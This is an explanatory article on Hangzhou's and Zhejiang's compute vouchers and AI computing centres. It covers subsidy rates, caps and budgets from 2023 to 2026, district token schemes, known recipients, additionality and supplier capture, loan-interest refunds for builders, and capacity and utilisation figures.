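# Compute vouchers and AI computing centres in Hangzhou and Zhejiang

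## What compute vouchers are and how Hangzhou came to issue them

A compute voucher (算力券) is a public subsidy that covers part of a firm's bill for renting AI computing power, up to a yearly cap. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China and the home of Alibaba and the AI company DeepSeek, has issued them since 2023. Its districts and other cities in the province have followed with their own. Cities outside Zhejiang have also issued vouchers. According to TechRadar's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*, which draws on the Financial Times, the policy reached start-ups in 17 Chinese cities.

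Over the same years, governments, telecom operators and companies have built AI computing centres (智算中心), data centres filled mainly with chips for training and running AI models. Official English texts usually call them "intelligent computing centres". The vouchers help firms pay for the computing power these centres supply. Each chip sits on a board, or card, and the industry describes the size of a cluster by its number of cards.

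### Why firms rent, and why small ones feel the bill most

AI firms need computing power to train models and to run them. In training, a developer passes a very large body of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers along the way. Training a big model can occupy thousands of linked cards for weeks, and the developer bears the cost before it has anything to sell. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Each request costs little, but the firm keeps paying as long as the model is in use, and the cost grows with the number of customers. Suppliers usually meter inference in tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces.

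Some applications use tokens much faster than others. An AI agent that looks up data and operates other software calls the model repeatedly to finish one task, an algorithm specialist told 祝 and 郑 (2026) in *涌金楼丨这笔token账，杭州出手了*. Video generation uses tokens faster still. Even experienced teams generate a clip three or four times to get a usable one, at a computing cost of about 3.5 yuan per second of footage, a Hangzhou founder told 孟, 肖 and 涂 (2026) in *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵 高新区（滨江）为“AI+OPC”算好“减负账*.

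Most small companies cannot afford to buy the hardware outright. The head of Xuanye Digital, a Hangzhou maker of AI video tools, told 窦 (2026), in *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心*, that one imported high-end server has cost as much as 2.5 million yuan and that a single project might need eight, or 20 million yuan before the business has proved itself. Prices have since risen. A machine with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for 3.8 million yuan in January 2026 and for 12 to 13 million by July, according to 朱, 徐 and 汪 (2026), in *Token Token Token词元之战*. Renting turns the upfront expense into a running cost, which a firm can cut when a project fails.

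Computing can still be a small firm's largest cost. The video founder, who has a core team of eight, said it made up nearly 90% of operating costs. At a second start-up, which sells software for writing tender documents, the share was 30 to 50%. Shao Shengxi runs a one-person company (OPC), the local policy term for a very small firm that relies on AI tools and often consists of a single founder. He finds overseas customers for factories, and told 窦 that with AI he could serve a hundred factories alone, but that computing had become his biggest expense.

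Large companies have the money and engineers to secure their own supply. Jing Rongwei, deputy general manager of Zhejiang Computing Power Technology (浙江算力科技), told 朱 and colleagues that a company of four or five people can neither buy cards nor find a dependable seller. Jing's company sells to such customers, and the founders mentioned above were speaking to official newspapers about public support, which most of them had received. The founders' figures show how high the bill can get, but they are not an average.

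### Paying the user or paying the builder

To make computing power cheaper, Hangzhou subsidises both those who use it and those who supply it. Both subsidies come from 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), the measures for the AI industry that the city government's general office signed on 18 July 2024. A firm that rents computing power can recover part of its contract cost through a compute voucher, and a company that builds a large facility can recover part of the interest on its bank loan.

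Subsidising builders risks paying for capacity that nobody uses. A voucher costs the city nothing until a firm has signed a contract and committed its own money to cover most of the price, so a centre with chips that nobody wants earns no voucher business.

Hangzhou's version departs a little from this theory. The vouchers the city added in 2024 apply only to capacity from AI computing centres in its own plan and from partners in its scheme for matching buyers and sellers. They therefore steer customers towards approved suppliers, who may receive part of the benefit through more orders or, when cards are scarce, higher prices.

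Officials measure the centres' computing capacity in P and EFLOPS. One P is 10^15 operations a second, and 1,000 P make 1 EFLOPS. In 2025 the city set out to expand from 25 to 50 EFLOPS (25,000 to 50,000 P), according to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025). Such totals are rough because the same chip performs more operations a second when it works with less precise numbers, and public figures often omit the precision.

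### Who sets the rules, who pays and who supplies

The provincial government decides which kinds of voucher to endorse and suggests ceilings for them. Three of its bodies share responsibility for vouchers: the department of economy and information technology, which handles industrial policy; the development and reform commission, the planning agency; and the finance department.

Hangzhou's bureau of economy and information technology has run the city's vouchers under the 2024 measures, which split the cost between the city and its districts and counties. Districts also run their own schemes. A July 2025 draft from Shangcheng district, *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施*, proposed to match whatever the city paid a firm, up to 5 million yuan a year. In Wenzhou, on the province's southern coast, by contrast, the city writes the rules and the districts make the payments, under 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）*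 (2025).

State-owned and private companies compete to supply computing power. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have sold monthly token packages since April 2026. China Telecom's cheapest package costs 9.9 yuan for 10 million tokens. Alibaba Cloud is the main private supplier in the local subsidy schemes.

The city's dispatch platform pools computing capacity from many suppliers and rents it to users. Jing's company led its construction under the city government's guidance, and it opened on 13 March 2025. Firms can choose a type of card and a rental period on the platform. Jiemian's *Hangzhou unveils first AI and cloud computing resource platform* lists compute vouchers among its five functions.

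### The budget from 2023 to 2026

Hangzhou began in 2023 by setting aside 50 million yuan of vouchers to help small and medium firms buy computing power, 祝 and 郑 report. A notice from the city government's general office that year, 杭政办函〔2023〕55号, very probably established the vouchers. Officials later listed it and the 2024 measures as the two documents that a new plan would replace.

The province took up the idea that December. 浙江省人民政府办公厅's guideline on the AI industry, *关于加快人工智能产业发展的指导意见* (2023), encouraged cities and counties to use their existing innovation and business-service vouchers for computing power, and supported those with the means in trying out "AI compute vouchers". It listed the economy and information technology department first among the responsible bodies, which in Zhejiang's documents marks the lead department.

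The July 2024 measures, in force from 19 August 2024 to 31 December 2027, raised the total to 250 million yuan a year (about 35 million US dollars), five times the 2023 figure. The added vouchers are open to firms of any size, so a scheme that began with small firms in mind could now spend much of its budget on large ones. Each firm can normally receive up to 8 million yuan, and 31 firms drawing that maximum would use almost the whole year's budget. Developers of large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, may exceed the cap.

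In 2025 the province gave vouchers firmer standing, mainly through the Zhejiang Provincial People's Government's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025; 浙政发〔2025〕10号). The document contains 27 measures (Global Times, *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry*, 2025) and runs from 31 May 2025 to 31 December 2027 (*Zhejiang*, 2025).

In the fifteenth measure, the province supports issuing compute vouchers in places "with conditions", which in Chinese policy language means places that can afford it. Local governments may pay up to 30% of what a firm actually spends under its contract if the computing power comes from Chinese-made chips, and up to 10% if it does not. The text also mentions a maximum of 8 million yuan. Projects with national backing follow national rules. Separate measures allow similar vouchers for AI models and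 training data. This time the development and reform commission is listed first among the responsible bodies, followed by the economy and information technology department.

The measure on compute vouchers commits no provincial money. The province's general economic policies for 2025, which appeared in draft as *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, encouraged localities to issue compute vouchers and promised "certain support" (一定支持) from the provincial budget. The final version retained this promise without specifying an amount or a cost-sharing formula, and the policies were valid only for 2025. A city planning a voucher scheme therefore had to assume that it would pay for most of it.

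In April 2025 Hangzhou published a draft for consultation, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025), that kept the 250 million yuan a year and extended the vouchers to payments for the use of AI models. Firms would also have been able to combine the city's vouchers with national "smart vouchers" (智能券) for computing power, models and data. The draft would have repealed the 2023 and 2024 texts and moved the lead role from the economy and information technology bureau to the city's development and reform commission. The province made the same change a month later.

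The final action plan followed on 4 June 2025, with 17 measures and 20 policies. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025), on the city's news site, puts the vouchers at 1 billion yuan over four years. China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) gives 10 billion, almost certainly a translation error. One billion over four years is 250 million a year, and the four years, 2024 to 2027, are the same ones the 2024 measures cover. The total therefore looks like the existing budget added up, not new money. The yearly figure is also the same whether or not the repeal in the April draft went through.

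The number of governments subsidising computing grew in 2025. 项, 胡 and 郑 (2026) report in *算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌 西湖区人工智能产业规模领跑全市* that West Lake district introduced compute vouchers and model vouchers in March, the first district in the city to do so. A finance official there explained that young teams had plenty of ideas, but the cost of computing was one of the main things holding them back. Shangcheng's matching proposal and Wenzhou's scheme followed in July and August. By then the city was advertising combined subsidies of up to 60%.

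In 2026 support shifted from renting machines towards paying for tokens. In March Binjiang district, the city's high-tech zone, opened a "token zone" with Alibaba Cloud. The district pays 60% of a small firm's computing costs there as credit in the firm's cloud account, with no application required. In April Shao received vouchers in Yuhang district that he could use directly to pay for tokens. The national industry ministry had also issued a notice in March to widen small firms' access to affordable computing power.

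In September, the city's talent service centre and Alibaba offered the smallest subsidy of all, a token card for anyone working in one of 35 start-up parks for students and recent graduates. Each card holds 10,000 credits for Alibaba's Qwen office assistant, worth about 500 yuan, with a limit of one per person (张, 2026, *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单*). The first recipients collected their cards on 20 September (沈, 2026, *别人发月饼，杭州送算力！35个大学生创业园 发放千问办公Token卡*). Meanwhile, Shangcheng was promoting token support for ten thousand developers (刘, 朱 and colleagues, 2026, *从算力券到全民token普惠 上城为万名开发者降低AI使用门槛*).

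The card's 500 yuan is small compared with what a start-up spends on tokens, which the talent centre estimates is commonly several thousand yuan a month for a team of ten. The card matters more because it changes who gets help. It goes to individuals and pays for office work, whereas the earlier vouchers went to firms and were mostly meant for training.

None of this seems to have changed the main budget, which 祝 and 郑 still gave as 250 million yuan a year in September 2026. In December, Jing told 窦 that users of the dispatch platform could still claim the city's vouchers on top of the platform's lower prices. But the monthly rent for one batch of high-end cards rose from 130,000 yuan in March 2026 to more than 200,000 by July, so a fixed budget covered at least a third less computing on hardware of that class.

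## What the vouchers pay, who qualifies and who has used them

Under Hangzhou's 2024 measures, a local firm that rents computing power can recover up to 20% of the contract cost, or up to 30% if it meets one of two conditions. The first is using Chinese-made chips to train models, run them or build applications. The second is selling services or developing agents based on a registered multimodal foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that its developer has filed with the authorities. The second condition includes no chip requirement, so firms that meet it can apparently claim 30% even on foreign hardware.

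All of these rates are maximums, and the city may pay less. Developers of multimodal foundation models may receive more than the usual cap of 8 million yuan a year, and the measures set no other limit for them.

### What a 10 million yuan contract earns

A firm that signs a 10 million yuan contract for domestic compute can get back up to 3 million yuan. On foreign chips it would normally get back up to 2 million. The subsidy reaches its 8 million yuan cap at a contract of about 26.7 million yuan at the 30% rate, or 40 million at the 20% rate, and the firm pays full price for any computing beyond that. A company that spends 100 million yuan a year recovers at most 8%, unless it develops multimodal foundation models.

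If vouchers cover 30% of each contract, the yearly budget of 250 million yuan supports about 833 million yuan of contracts. At 20%, it supports 1.25 billion yuan. Both amounts are small compared with China's compute-rental market, which totalled 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, according to China Academy of Information and Communications Technology figures in Huanqiu's *百亿级算力合作大单密集现身* (2026).

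A firm that qualifies under several similar policies can claim only under the most generous one. This rule seems to conflict with Shangcheng's 2025 proposal to match whatever the city paid, unless officials treat the match as a top-up rather than a duplicate. With the match, the firm with the 10 million yuan contract could have received 6 million yuan.

### From contract to payment

The 2024 measures contain no claim procedure, but the economy and information technology bureau's voucher for digitising factories (数改券) gives some idea of how the bureau runs subsidies. It repays 20% of what a manufacturer has actually paid under a contract, up to 200,000 yuan a year, as 汪 and 马 (2026) report in *@杭州企业 制造业“专用补贴券”来了*. Companies apply online, and early applicants have priority until the money runs out. A company may not use the same invoice to claim a second city subsidy of the same kind. For yearly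 services, such as paid access to an AI model, the voucher covers only the first year.

Nanjing, in neighbouring Jiangsu province, has published detailed rules specifically for compute vouchers, and Hangzhou's steps are probably similar. If the firm with the 10 million yuan contract were in Nanjing, its contract would have to state the parties, date, signatories, service and price, under the industry bureau's *2025年度南京市工业和信息化发展专项资金项目（第三批）申报指南* (2025). The firm would apply after using the computing power and paying the bill, and would submit the contract, invoices, proof of payment and proof of delivery. It would also need a special audit report because the contract exceeds 2 million yuan. Nanjing pays up to 30%, capped at 2 million yuan a year, so the firm would get 2 million.

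Some cities' subsidies cover only part of a firm's computing bill. Nanjing excludes storage, networking and security services. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* limits the subsidy to the part of the rent that pays for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Each round of claims there covers six months, and a firm can receive up to 20 million yuan a year.

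Both places also require the firm and its supplier to be unaffiliated, as does Jiangxi province in its *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026). This guards against fraud in which two companies with the same owner invoice each other for computing that nobody used and collect 30% of the invented price. Hangzhou's 2024 measures don't include this condition, although the bureau may well impose it when it takes applications.

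Reimbursing firms afterwards protects the budget, but a firm has to pay 10 million yuan before it gets 3 million back. That suits a company with cash in the bank better than a start-up that cannot pay the full bill up front.

### Smaller caps, bigger discounts

Other cities and districts have similar schemes, but almost all the figures differ. Wenzhou caps its compute vouchers at 500,000 yuan a year, so a firm with a 10 million yuan contract could get 3 million yuan in Hangzhou but only 500,000 in Wenzhou. However, the rules from 温州市人民政府办公室 allow universities and research institutes to claim as well as firms. Claimants can get up to another 500,000 yuan in vouchers for using other companies' AI models, and each district can reward up to five high-quality datasets a year. The city also encourages banks to lend against computing contracts, which might help firms pay the bill before their subsidy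 arrives.

Binjiang district has cut the most paperwork. 孟 and colleagues report that its officials connected their systems to Alibaba Cloud's, so firms on the district's register receive the credit automatically. Firms still have to spend first, and they can use the credit for more cloud services but not for wages or rent.

Shangcheng applies its discount at purchase. Since 10 September 2026, people who work or study in Hangzhou have been able to get 44% off a quarterly subscription to coding tools from the AI company Zhipu, or 51% off a yearly one, as 刘 and colleagues report. The cheapest yearly plan falls from 1,416 yuan to 693.84. Firms registered in the district get 55% off a yearly team plan, which cuts the price of a standard seat from 7,176 yuan to 3,229.20. A firm can normally save up to 1 million yuan, a limit it would reach at about 250 standard seats. The discount combines public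 money with a price cut by Zhipu, and the district has not announced how the two divide it.

| Scheme | Who can claim | Rate and limit | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou city voucher | Firms of any size | Up to 30% or 20% of a computing contract; 8 million yuan a year | Subsidy on the contract |
| Wenzhou | Firms, universities and research institutes | Up to 30% or 10% of contract spending; 500,000 yuan a year | Subsidy from the district |
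| West Lake (Xihu) | Small and medium firms; open-source community | Awards to firms average about 221,000 yuan | Subsidy from the district |
| Shangcheng coding plan | People working or studying in Hangzhou; firms registered in the district | 44 to 55% off; 1 million yuan per firm | Discount at purchase |
| Binjiang token zone | Small AI firms on the district's register | 60% of computing costs | Alibaba Cloud credit |
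| City token card | People working in 35 start-up parks | About 500 yuan, one card each | Prepaid credits |

The token card is the easiest to get. Applicants show a work badge or similar proof at the park's office, and nobody assesses their business. But 徐晓风 (2026) reports in *初创团队福利！杭州试点为创业者发放token卡* that the first batch had only 1,000 cards. At about 500 yuan each, the batch was worth about 500,000 yuan, or 0.2% of the yearly voucher budget. Mei Qi, who makes short AI dramas alone, told 张 that subscriptions to AI tools start at 10,000 yuan a month, so a card would cover a day or two.

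### Who has received the money

Hangzhou does not appear to have published a list of recipients or how much of its 250 million yuan voucher budget firms have claimed. In 杭州市财政局's *关于杭州市及市本级2024年预算执行情况和2025年预算草案的报告* (2025), the finance bureau reported the size of the budget to the city's people's congress, but firms may have drawn much less. The bureau's account of its 2024 spending includes the vouchers in a 7.57 billion yuan total for industry and gives no separate figure for voucher payments.

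West Lake district has given the clearest figures. According to 项 and colleagues, it has paid small and medium firms 16.6 million yuan in compute subsidies since 2024, through 75 awards averaging about 221,000 yuan. The count includes repeat awards, so fewer than 75 firms may have benefited. Compute was a small part of the district's support for the industry, which came to more than 300 million yuan in 2026 alone.

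One recipient, the weather-forecasting company Mitatan (米塔碳), got 1.47 million yuan in 2025, nearly a tenth of what West Lake paid firms over the whole period. If the vouchers covered 30% of its computing bill, that bill was almost 5 million yuan. Mitatan's model produces hourly forecasts for 15 days ahead, for customers such as power companies, and the firm now updates them 24 times a day instead of four. The district did not disclose its award to another recipient, Xihu Xinchen (西湖心辰), which develops a language model and companion robots.

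West Lake District recently spent 26.85 million yuan on compute vouchers for an open-source AI community. This is the largest single payment it has disclosed, and more than all 75 awards to firms combined. Officials did not name the recipient, but the context suggests it was ModelScope (魔搭社区), a platform in the district where developers share models and data. Supporting a platform can reach individuals who would never file a claim, but it also lets the platform decide who gets the computing power. The district has not reported how many developers have used that computing power or for what.

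Chen Yufeng's tender-software company in Binjiang spends several tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing and received its first credit, a little over 20,000 yuan, in October 2026. At the 60% rate, that is the credit for roughly one month's bill. The first holders of the city's token cards included Mo Zhuorui, head of research and development at a company founded in January, and Zhang Peng, a master's student at Zhejiang University. Zhang's robotics firm already has revenue above 3 million yuan, and AI writes 80 to 90% of the code for its algorithms, he said. A 500 yuan card is welcome to such a firm but is unlikely to change its plans.

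Token subsidies may also stay within the software industry unless officials recruit other users. 徐 and 梁 (2026) report in *浙北Token运营平台上线 精准赋能五大领域* that software and IT firms account for 87.9% of token spending on Alibaba Cloud's model platform in Huzhou, in northern Zhejiang, and manufacturers for very little. Huzhou opened its own token platform on 31 August 2026, partly to redeem token vouchers, and hopes to attract local factories. The platform's operator expects an AI model for checking product quality to cost a factory only a few thousand yuan a month.

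### How much of the computing is new

West Lake's revenue figures don't show whether the vouchers helped its AI companies grow. The companies took in 91.8 billion yuan from January to July 2026, up 27.2% on the year before, and a district finance official told 项 and colleagues that small grants had brought in much larger sums. But all the compute subsidies described above, including the payment for the open-source community, amount to less than 0.05% of that revenue. The district has not compared the recipients with similar firms that got nothing, and demand for AI was rising quickly across China anyway.

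The important measure is additionality, the part of the subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy. It can vary widely, as three hypothetical firms show, each with a 10 million yuan computing contract and a 3 million yuan voucher. The first needs exactly that much computing and would have paid full price, so the voucher adds nothing to its computing and 3 million yuan to its profits. The second has only 7 million yuan to spend and would have bought that much computing without the voucher, so the voucher adds 3 million yuan of computing. The third would have dropped the project at full price, so the voucher brings about all 10 million yuan of spending.

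Hangzhou probably has all three kinds, in unknown proportions. Large contracts and payment in arrears attract firms that could have paid anyway. Very small companies can spend most of their budget on computing, so vouchers are more likely to change what they do. Chen said he would spend the money he saved on improving the product, which suggests some new activity, but his company was already covering its costs from sales.

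A district can also gain a company that another city loses. Qiwan Zhichuang (启湾智创), the AI video start-up that spends most of its budget on computing, moved from Shanghai to Binjiang in August 2026. Its co-founder, Pan Yuanbin, had looked at several cities and found Binjiang's computing support the most considerate. The move adds little for China as a whole unless the firm now does more than it would have in Shanghai.

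The cleanest way to measure how much extra activity vouchers generate is to award them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. No Chinese city seems to have tried this with computing, but two European experiments with innovation vouchers offer indirect evidence. In 2004 the Dutch government drew lots among 1,044 applications from small and medium firms and awarded 100 vouchers, each worth up to 7,500 euros, for research by public institutes. Maarten Cornet and colleagues at CPB, the government's economic research bureau, estimated that eight in ten vouchers paid for research that the firms would not otherwise have commissioned.

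Britain's Creative Credits trial followed firms for longer. The innovation foundation Nesta chose 150 small firms around Manchester by lottery and gave each 4,000 pounds towards a project with a creative business, such as a design studio. The firms had to add at least 1,000 pounds. Hasan Bakhshi and colleagues found that the winners innovated more and increased their sales faster in the six months after their projects ended. After a year, the researchers could no longer detect a significant difference.

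Hangzhou's main voucher pays less than a third of the price of computing power, which AI companies need, whereas both trials paid most of the price of something many small firms had never bought. The Hangzhou voucher's additionality is therefore probably well below the Dutch eight in ten, particularly on large contracts. The coding discounts and token cards are closer to the European vouchers, because some users will be trying the tools for the first time. Even so, part of their effect may be to make firms switch suppliers. The head of a two-person company in Shangcheng that already spends almost 4,000 yuan a month on AI tools told 刘 and colleagues that the discount would lead it to favour Chinese models.

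### When sellers keep the discount

A subsidy to customers can end up with suppliers. Suppose a supplier rents out all its cards at 100 yuan an hour and cannot get more cards. If every customer holds a 30% voucher, they can bid the price up to about 143 yuan and still pay only 100. The supplier collects the extra 43, and customers do no more computing. If the supplier has idle cards, competition keeps the price near 100 and customers pay about 70.

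Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing power. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, below its target. Its president, Liu Chiping, said this was because the company had long been unable to find chips to buy.

Hangzhou's vouchers are too small to have moved the national rental price. The contracts they can support in a year equal about 0.3% of China's rental market at its early 2026 pace. If the vouchers have raised prices, the effect is more likely to be local. Customers can use city vouchers only with approved suppliers, and suppliers who know this can quote them slightly more than other customers. Comparing what firms with and without vouchers paid for the same card in the same month would show any such mark-up, but the city hasn't published the necessary data.

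舒书, a commentator, argues in *当算力变成消费券* (2026) that leading firms capture most of the gains from such subsidies across China. Some places exclude small teams. One district of Wuhan, for example, requires yearly revenue of 5 million yuan or a staff of 20. Many firms mainly pay for tokens, yet their local governments offer vouchers for renting machines. Where a subsidy works only on a local platform, adapting software to that platform can cost as much as the subsidy saves. 舒书 also warns that firms may inflate their usage to collect more. Normally a firm would lose money by doing this, since even with Binjiang's 60% subsidy it pays 40% of the price of every wasted token, but it could profit if the seller secretly returned part of the price.

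Suppliers can benefit even when they do not raise their prices. Alibaba provides the city's token cards and Binjiang's credits, and Zhipu provides Shangcheng's coding plans. Each gains users who may stay after the subsidy ends, which helps explain why Zhipu is willing to accept a lower price. After companies in Binjiang asked for more models in the token zone, the district began planning to add them.

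## How the computing centres are financed, shared and limited

Under Hangzhou's 2024 measures, a new computing centre qualifies for an interest subsidy if it costs at least 50 million yuan and fits the city's overall plan for computing facilities. The builder borrows from a partner bank at a preferential rate, and the city refunds up to 1.5 percentage points of that rate. The refund cannot exceed half the interest the builder has paid and is limited to 10 million yuan a year per company.

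A company that borrows 500 million yuan at 3% pays 15 million a year in interest and can get up to 7.5 million back, which is the maximum under both of the first two limits. At 2% it would pay 10 million and get back at most 5 million. At 4% it would pay 20 million but still get back at most 7.5 million, because of the 1.5-point limit. The yearly cap matters only for loans above about 667 million yuan.

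The refund can halve the cost of borrowing, but it is small compared with the cost of the hardware. If the company spent the whole loan on servers and wrote them off over five years, the servers would lose 100 million yuan of value a year. Clusters of 10,000 cards usually take six to eight years to pay for themselves and run a high risk of losses in the first two or three, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026). A refund of 7.5 million yuan might be enough to help a centre that nearly breaks even cover its costs. It can't make up for a lack of customers, but the measures set no minimum level of use, so an unused centre could still collect it.

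The 50 million yuan threshold excludes fewer projects than it once did. At July 2026 prices, four servers with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about that much.

The measures also encourage banks to accept servers as security for loans. Chips usually make poor security because they go out of date quickly, but the shortage has helped the best ones hold their value. 郭 reports that some high-end cards are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. Builders can also seek money from state policy banks, or sell shares in a finished facility through a real estate investment trust (REIT) and use the proceeds to fund the next one.

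A 2025 consultation draft on public finance and lending, *关于财政金融协同支持科技创新产业创新高质量融合发展的若干措施*, kept the same rates and caps. It would have opened the refund to any compliant project that was large enough, even if it was not in the city's plan. Hangzhou does not appear to have published a list of the builders that have received refunds.

### Who owns the centres

The Hangzhou AI Computing Centre in Binjiang is well known but small by current standards. In May 2024, the district's *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策* (2024) set a target of expanding its public computing capacity to at least 500 P by 2025, and to 1,000 P if possible. Even 1,000 P is less than 2% of the capacity Hangzhou reported two years later. The district encouraged the centre to offer free trials and help customers move their software onto its machines, and promised to pay up to half the cost of customers' contracts there.

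The telecom operators run much larger networks. China Mobile had 11.5 EFLOPS of AI computing in Zhejiang by October 2026, out of 73.8 nationwide, according to Xinhua's *乌镇峰会前，看看藏在“浙”里的算力网* (2026). The company has new centres in Hangzhou and in Jiashan, a county of Jiaxing between Hangzhou and Shanghai. China Telecom has hubs in Hangzhou, Ningbo, Jiaxing and Jinhua. China Unicom has sites in Linping, a district of Hangzhou, and in Wuzhen, a town in Jiaxing.

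China Telecom's Hangzhou centre used 5.44 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in June 2026, an average load of about 7.6 megawatts, after a fourfold rise in a year. Its managers plan to install 1,000 kilowatts of solar panels and a battery and to refit the building, which they expect to save 8 to 12% of the centre's electricity. Panels of that size would supply only 1 or 2% of what the centre now uses, so most of the saving would have to come from the battery and the refit.

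Hangzhou Steel, a state-owned group, has two centres in the city's Gongshu district, as 潘, 柳 and colleagues (2026) report in *两大重磅省级平台落户拱墅*. In August 2026 it launched a provincial data company, with 2 billion yuan of registered capital, to prepare government and industry data for AI firms.

Jiaxing has attracted private builders as well as the operators. The computing company 是石科技 recently opened a centre in Pinghu, another part of the city. The company's chairman said in *嘉兴算力产业“算”出发展新空间* (宋, 付 and 李, 2026) that it serves more than 200 customers nationwide and had taken more than 3 billion yuan of orders in 2026 by early November. By then, China Mobile's Jiashan centre had passed its first acceptance checks.

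By the province's count, the five planned clusters of 10,000 cards now exist. Dong Zhao, deputy head of the provincial department of economy and information technology, gave that number for October 2026, as 黄 (2026) reports in *浙江算力规模超198EFLOPS，智算占比96%，AI正走进乡村、医院和路口*. Only Runze's cluster in Pinghu was named, so it is hard to check whether the other four are the ones originally planned.

One of them may be at the Zhejiang New-type Computing Centre (浙江新型算力中心), which had a 13,000 P cluster in use by June, according to *浙江聚力打造人工智能创新发展高地* (杨, 2026). With 10,000 cards, that would be about 1.3 P per card, a plausible speed for a high-end chip. Jing Rongwei of Zhejiang Computing Power Technology said the cluster could train two of the latest DeepSeek models at once. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) reports that China had 42 clusters of 10,000 cards at the end of 2025.

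### Hangzhou's lead and Jiaxing's 60%

Hangzhou had 56 EFLOPS in more than 120 computing centres in July 2026, the most of any city in the province, according to *杭州打造平台助算力产业低碳转型* (胡, 张 and colleagues, 2026). The city may have met its target of 50 EFLOPS of AI computing by the end of 2025, but the July figure doesn't confirm this because it covers computing centres of every kind and dates from seven months after the deadline.

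Zhejiang's computing capacity passed 156 EFLOPS during 2025. It reached 197 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, according to Zhejiang Daily's *浙江深化“数字浙江”建设 打造人工智能创新发展高地* (2026). In October it was more than 198 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. The province counted 113 centres that month, fewer than Hangzhou alone had reported in July, while the electricity company State Grid has 198 computing centres as customers in Zhejiang. Officials are evidently using different definitions of a centre, and their capacity figures may not match exactly either.

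In November, Jiaxing was said to hold over 60% of the province's capacity, including centres still under construction. Hangzhou leads in capacity already running, with 56 EFLOPS, or about 28% of the provincial total, so Jiaxing must have had less in operation. To reach 60% of everything built or under way, Jiaxing would need at least 155 EFLOPS under construction, even if no other city in Zhejiang were building anything. That is almost as much as the whole province had in 2025. If Jiaxing is building less than that, the two cities must be measuring capacity differently.

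Hangzhou's centres draw about 520 megawatts and use half the electricity consumed by computing centres in Zhejiang. They therefore use far more power per unit of computing than centres elsewhere. Older and general-purpose servers would explain some of this, since they perform fewer operations for the same electricity. The city's centres may also be busier. Electricity makes up nearly 60% of their daily running costs, so a centre with old equipment has trouble competing on price even when its building and servers are already paid for.

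### Buying from the dispatch platform

Hangzhou's dispatch platform, which Jing's company runs, works much like an online shop. Once a customer has chosen its cards and signed a contract, the platform finds the capacity among its suppliers and provides a ready-to-use system. A firm that only wants to use AI models can access all the models on the platform through one connection, without negotiating with each model company or adapting its software to each model.

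Jing told 窦 that by December 2026 the platform offered more than 20 types of card and had 25 partner companies. Jing said its prices were 10 to 15% below the market. At those prices, computing that costs 1 million yuan elsewhere would cost 850,000 to 900,000 yuan, and a city voucher could reduce that to between 595,000 and 720,000 yuan. Nobody seems to have checked the platform's prices independently.

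Speed can matter as much as price. Soon after the launch, a special-effects start-up urgently needed a large amount of computing. Leading suppliers had told it that it would have to wait two or three weeks to start. According to Jing, the platform arranged the capacity within a day.

Pooling computing also makes sense because customers need it at different times. Film and entertainment companies rent in bursts, while shops and traditional businesses use small, steady amounts. Laboratories need a lot and care most about security and reliability. AI companies' needs rise and fall, and they are the most sensitive to price. A shared pool can give one customer the cards that another has just stopped using, but this helps less when everybody wants the same high-end card.

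By June the platform had served nearly 100 small and medium firms, and its total sales had passed 200 million yuan. That would average about 2 million yuan per firm, though laboratories probably account for some of the sales. 是石科技's orders in Pinghu in 2026 were about 15 times the platform's June total. By December the platform had served over 130 small and medium firms and had more than 400 registered users. Customers use around 50 billion tokens a day through it, up from a few billion when it first offered models. That is about 0.04% of the more than 140 trillion tokens a day that China as a whole was using in March.

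Small firms often need less than 10 P each, so the platform's pool of more than 13,000 P could serve over a thousand of them at once. The pool equals nearly a quarter of Hangzhou's total capacity, though some of it may be outside the city.

The pool is also the same size as the cluster at the Zhejiang New-type Computing Centre. This could be a coincidence, but Jing speaks for both the platform and the centre, and the cluster may make up most of what the platform rents out. If so, the platform does less to find customers for other companies' idle machines than its list of 25 partners suggests, and its operator has a reason to send customers to its own cards first.

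### Scarce cards and idle machines

High-end cards have been hard to find in Zhejiang since the start of 2026, and rents for them have risen steeply. Yet Jing, speaking of the industry in general, told Dou that some AI computing centres are less than half used. Even during a shortage, a centre can be half unused if it lacks the particular cards buyers want, fast connections, or engineers who can keep the cards working.

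The most quoted national figure, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is that China used 36.8% of its AI computing capacity in 2025. The academy counted about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card for one hour) available and 1.4 billion used, as 赛格大道 (2026) reports in *全国500座智算中心*.

This count probably leaves out much of the country's hardware. About 434,000 cards running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours. If China's AI capacity at the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, were divided among that many cards, each would provide 3.7 PFLOPS, more than three times the speed of an Nvidia H100 at the same precision. Capacity grew during the year, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. If the missing cards belong to big cloud companies, the true idle share is lower. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers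 are idle.

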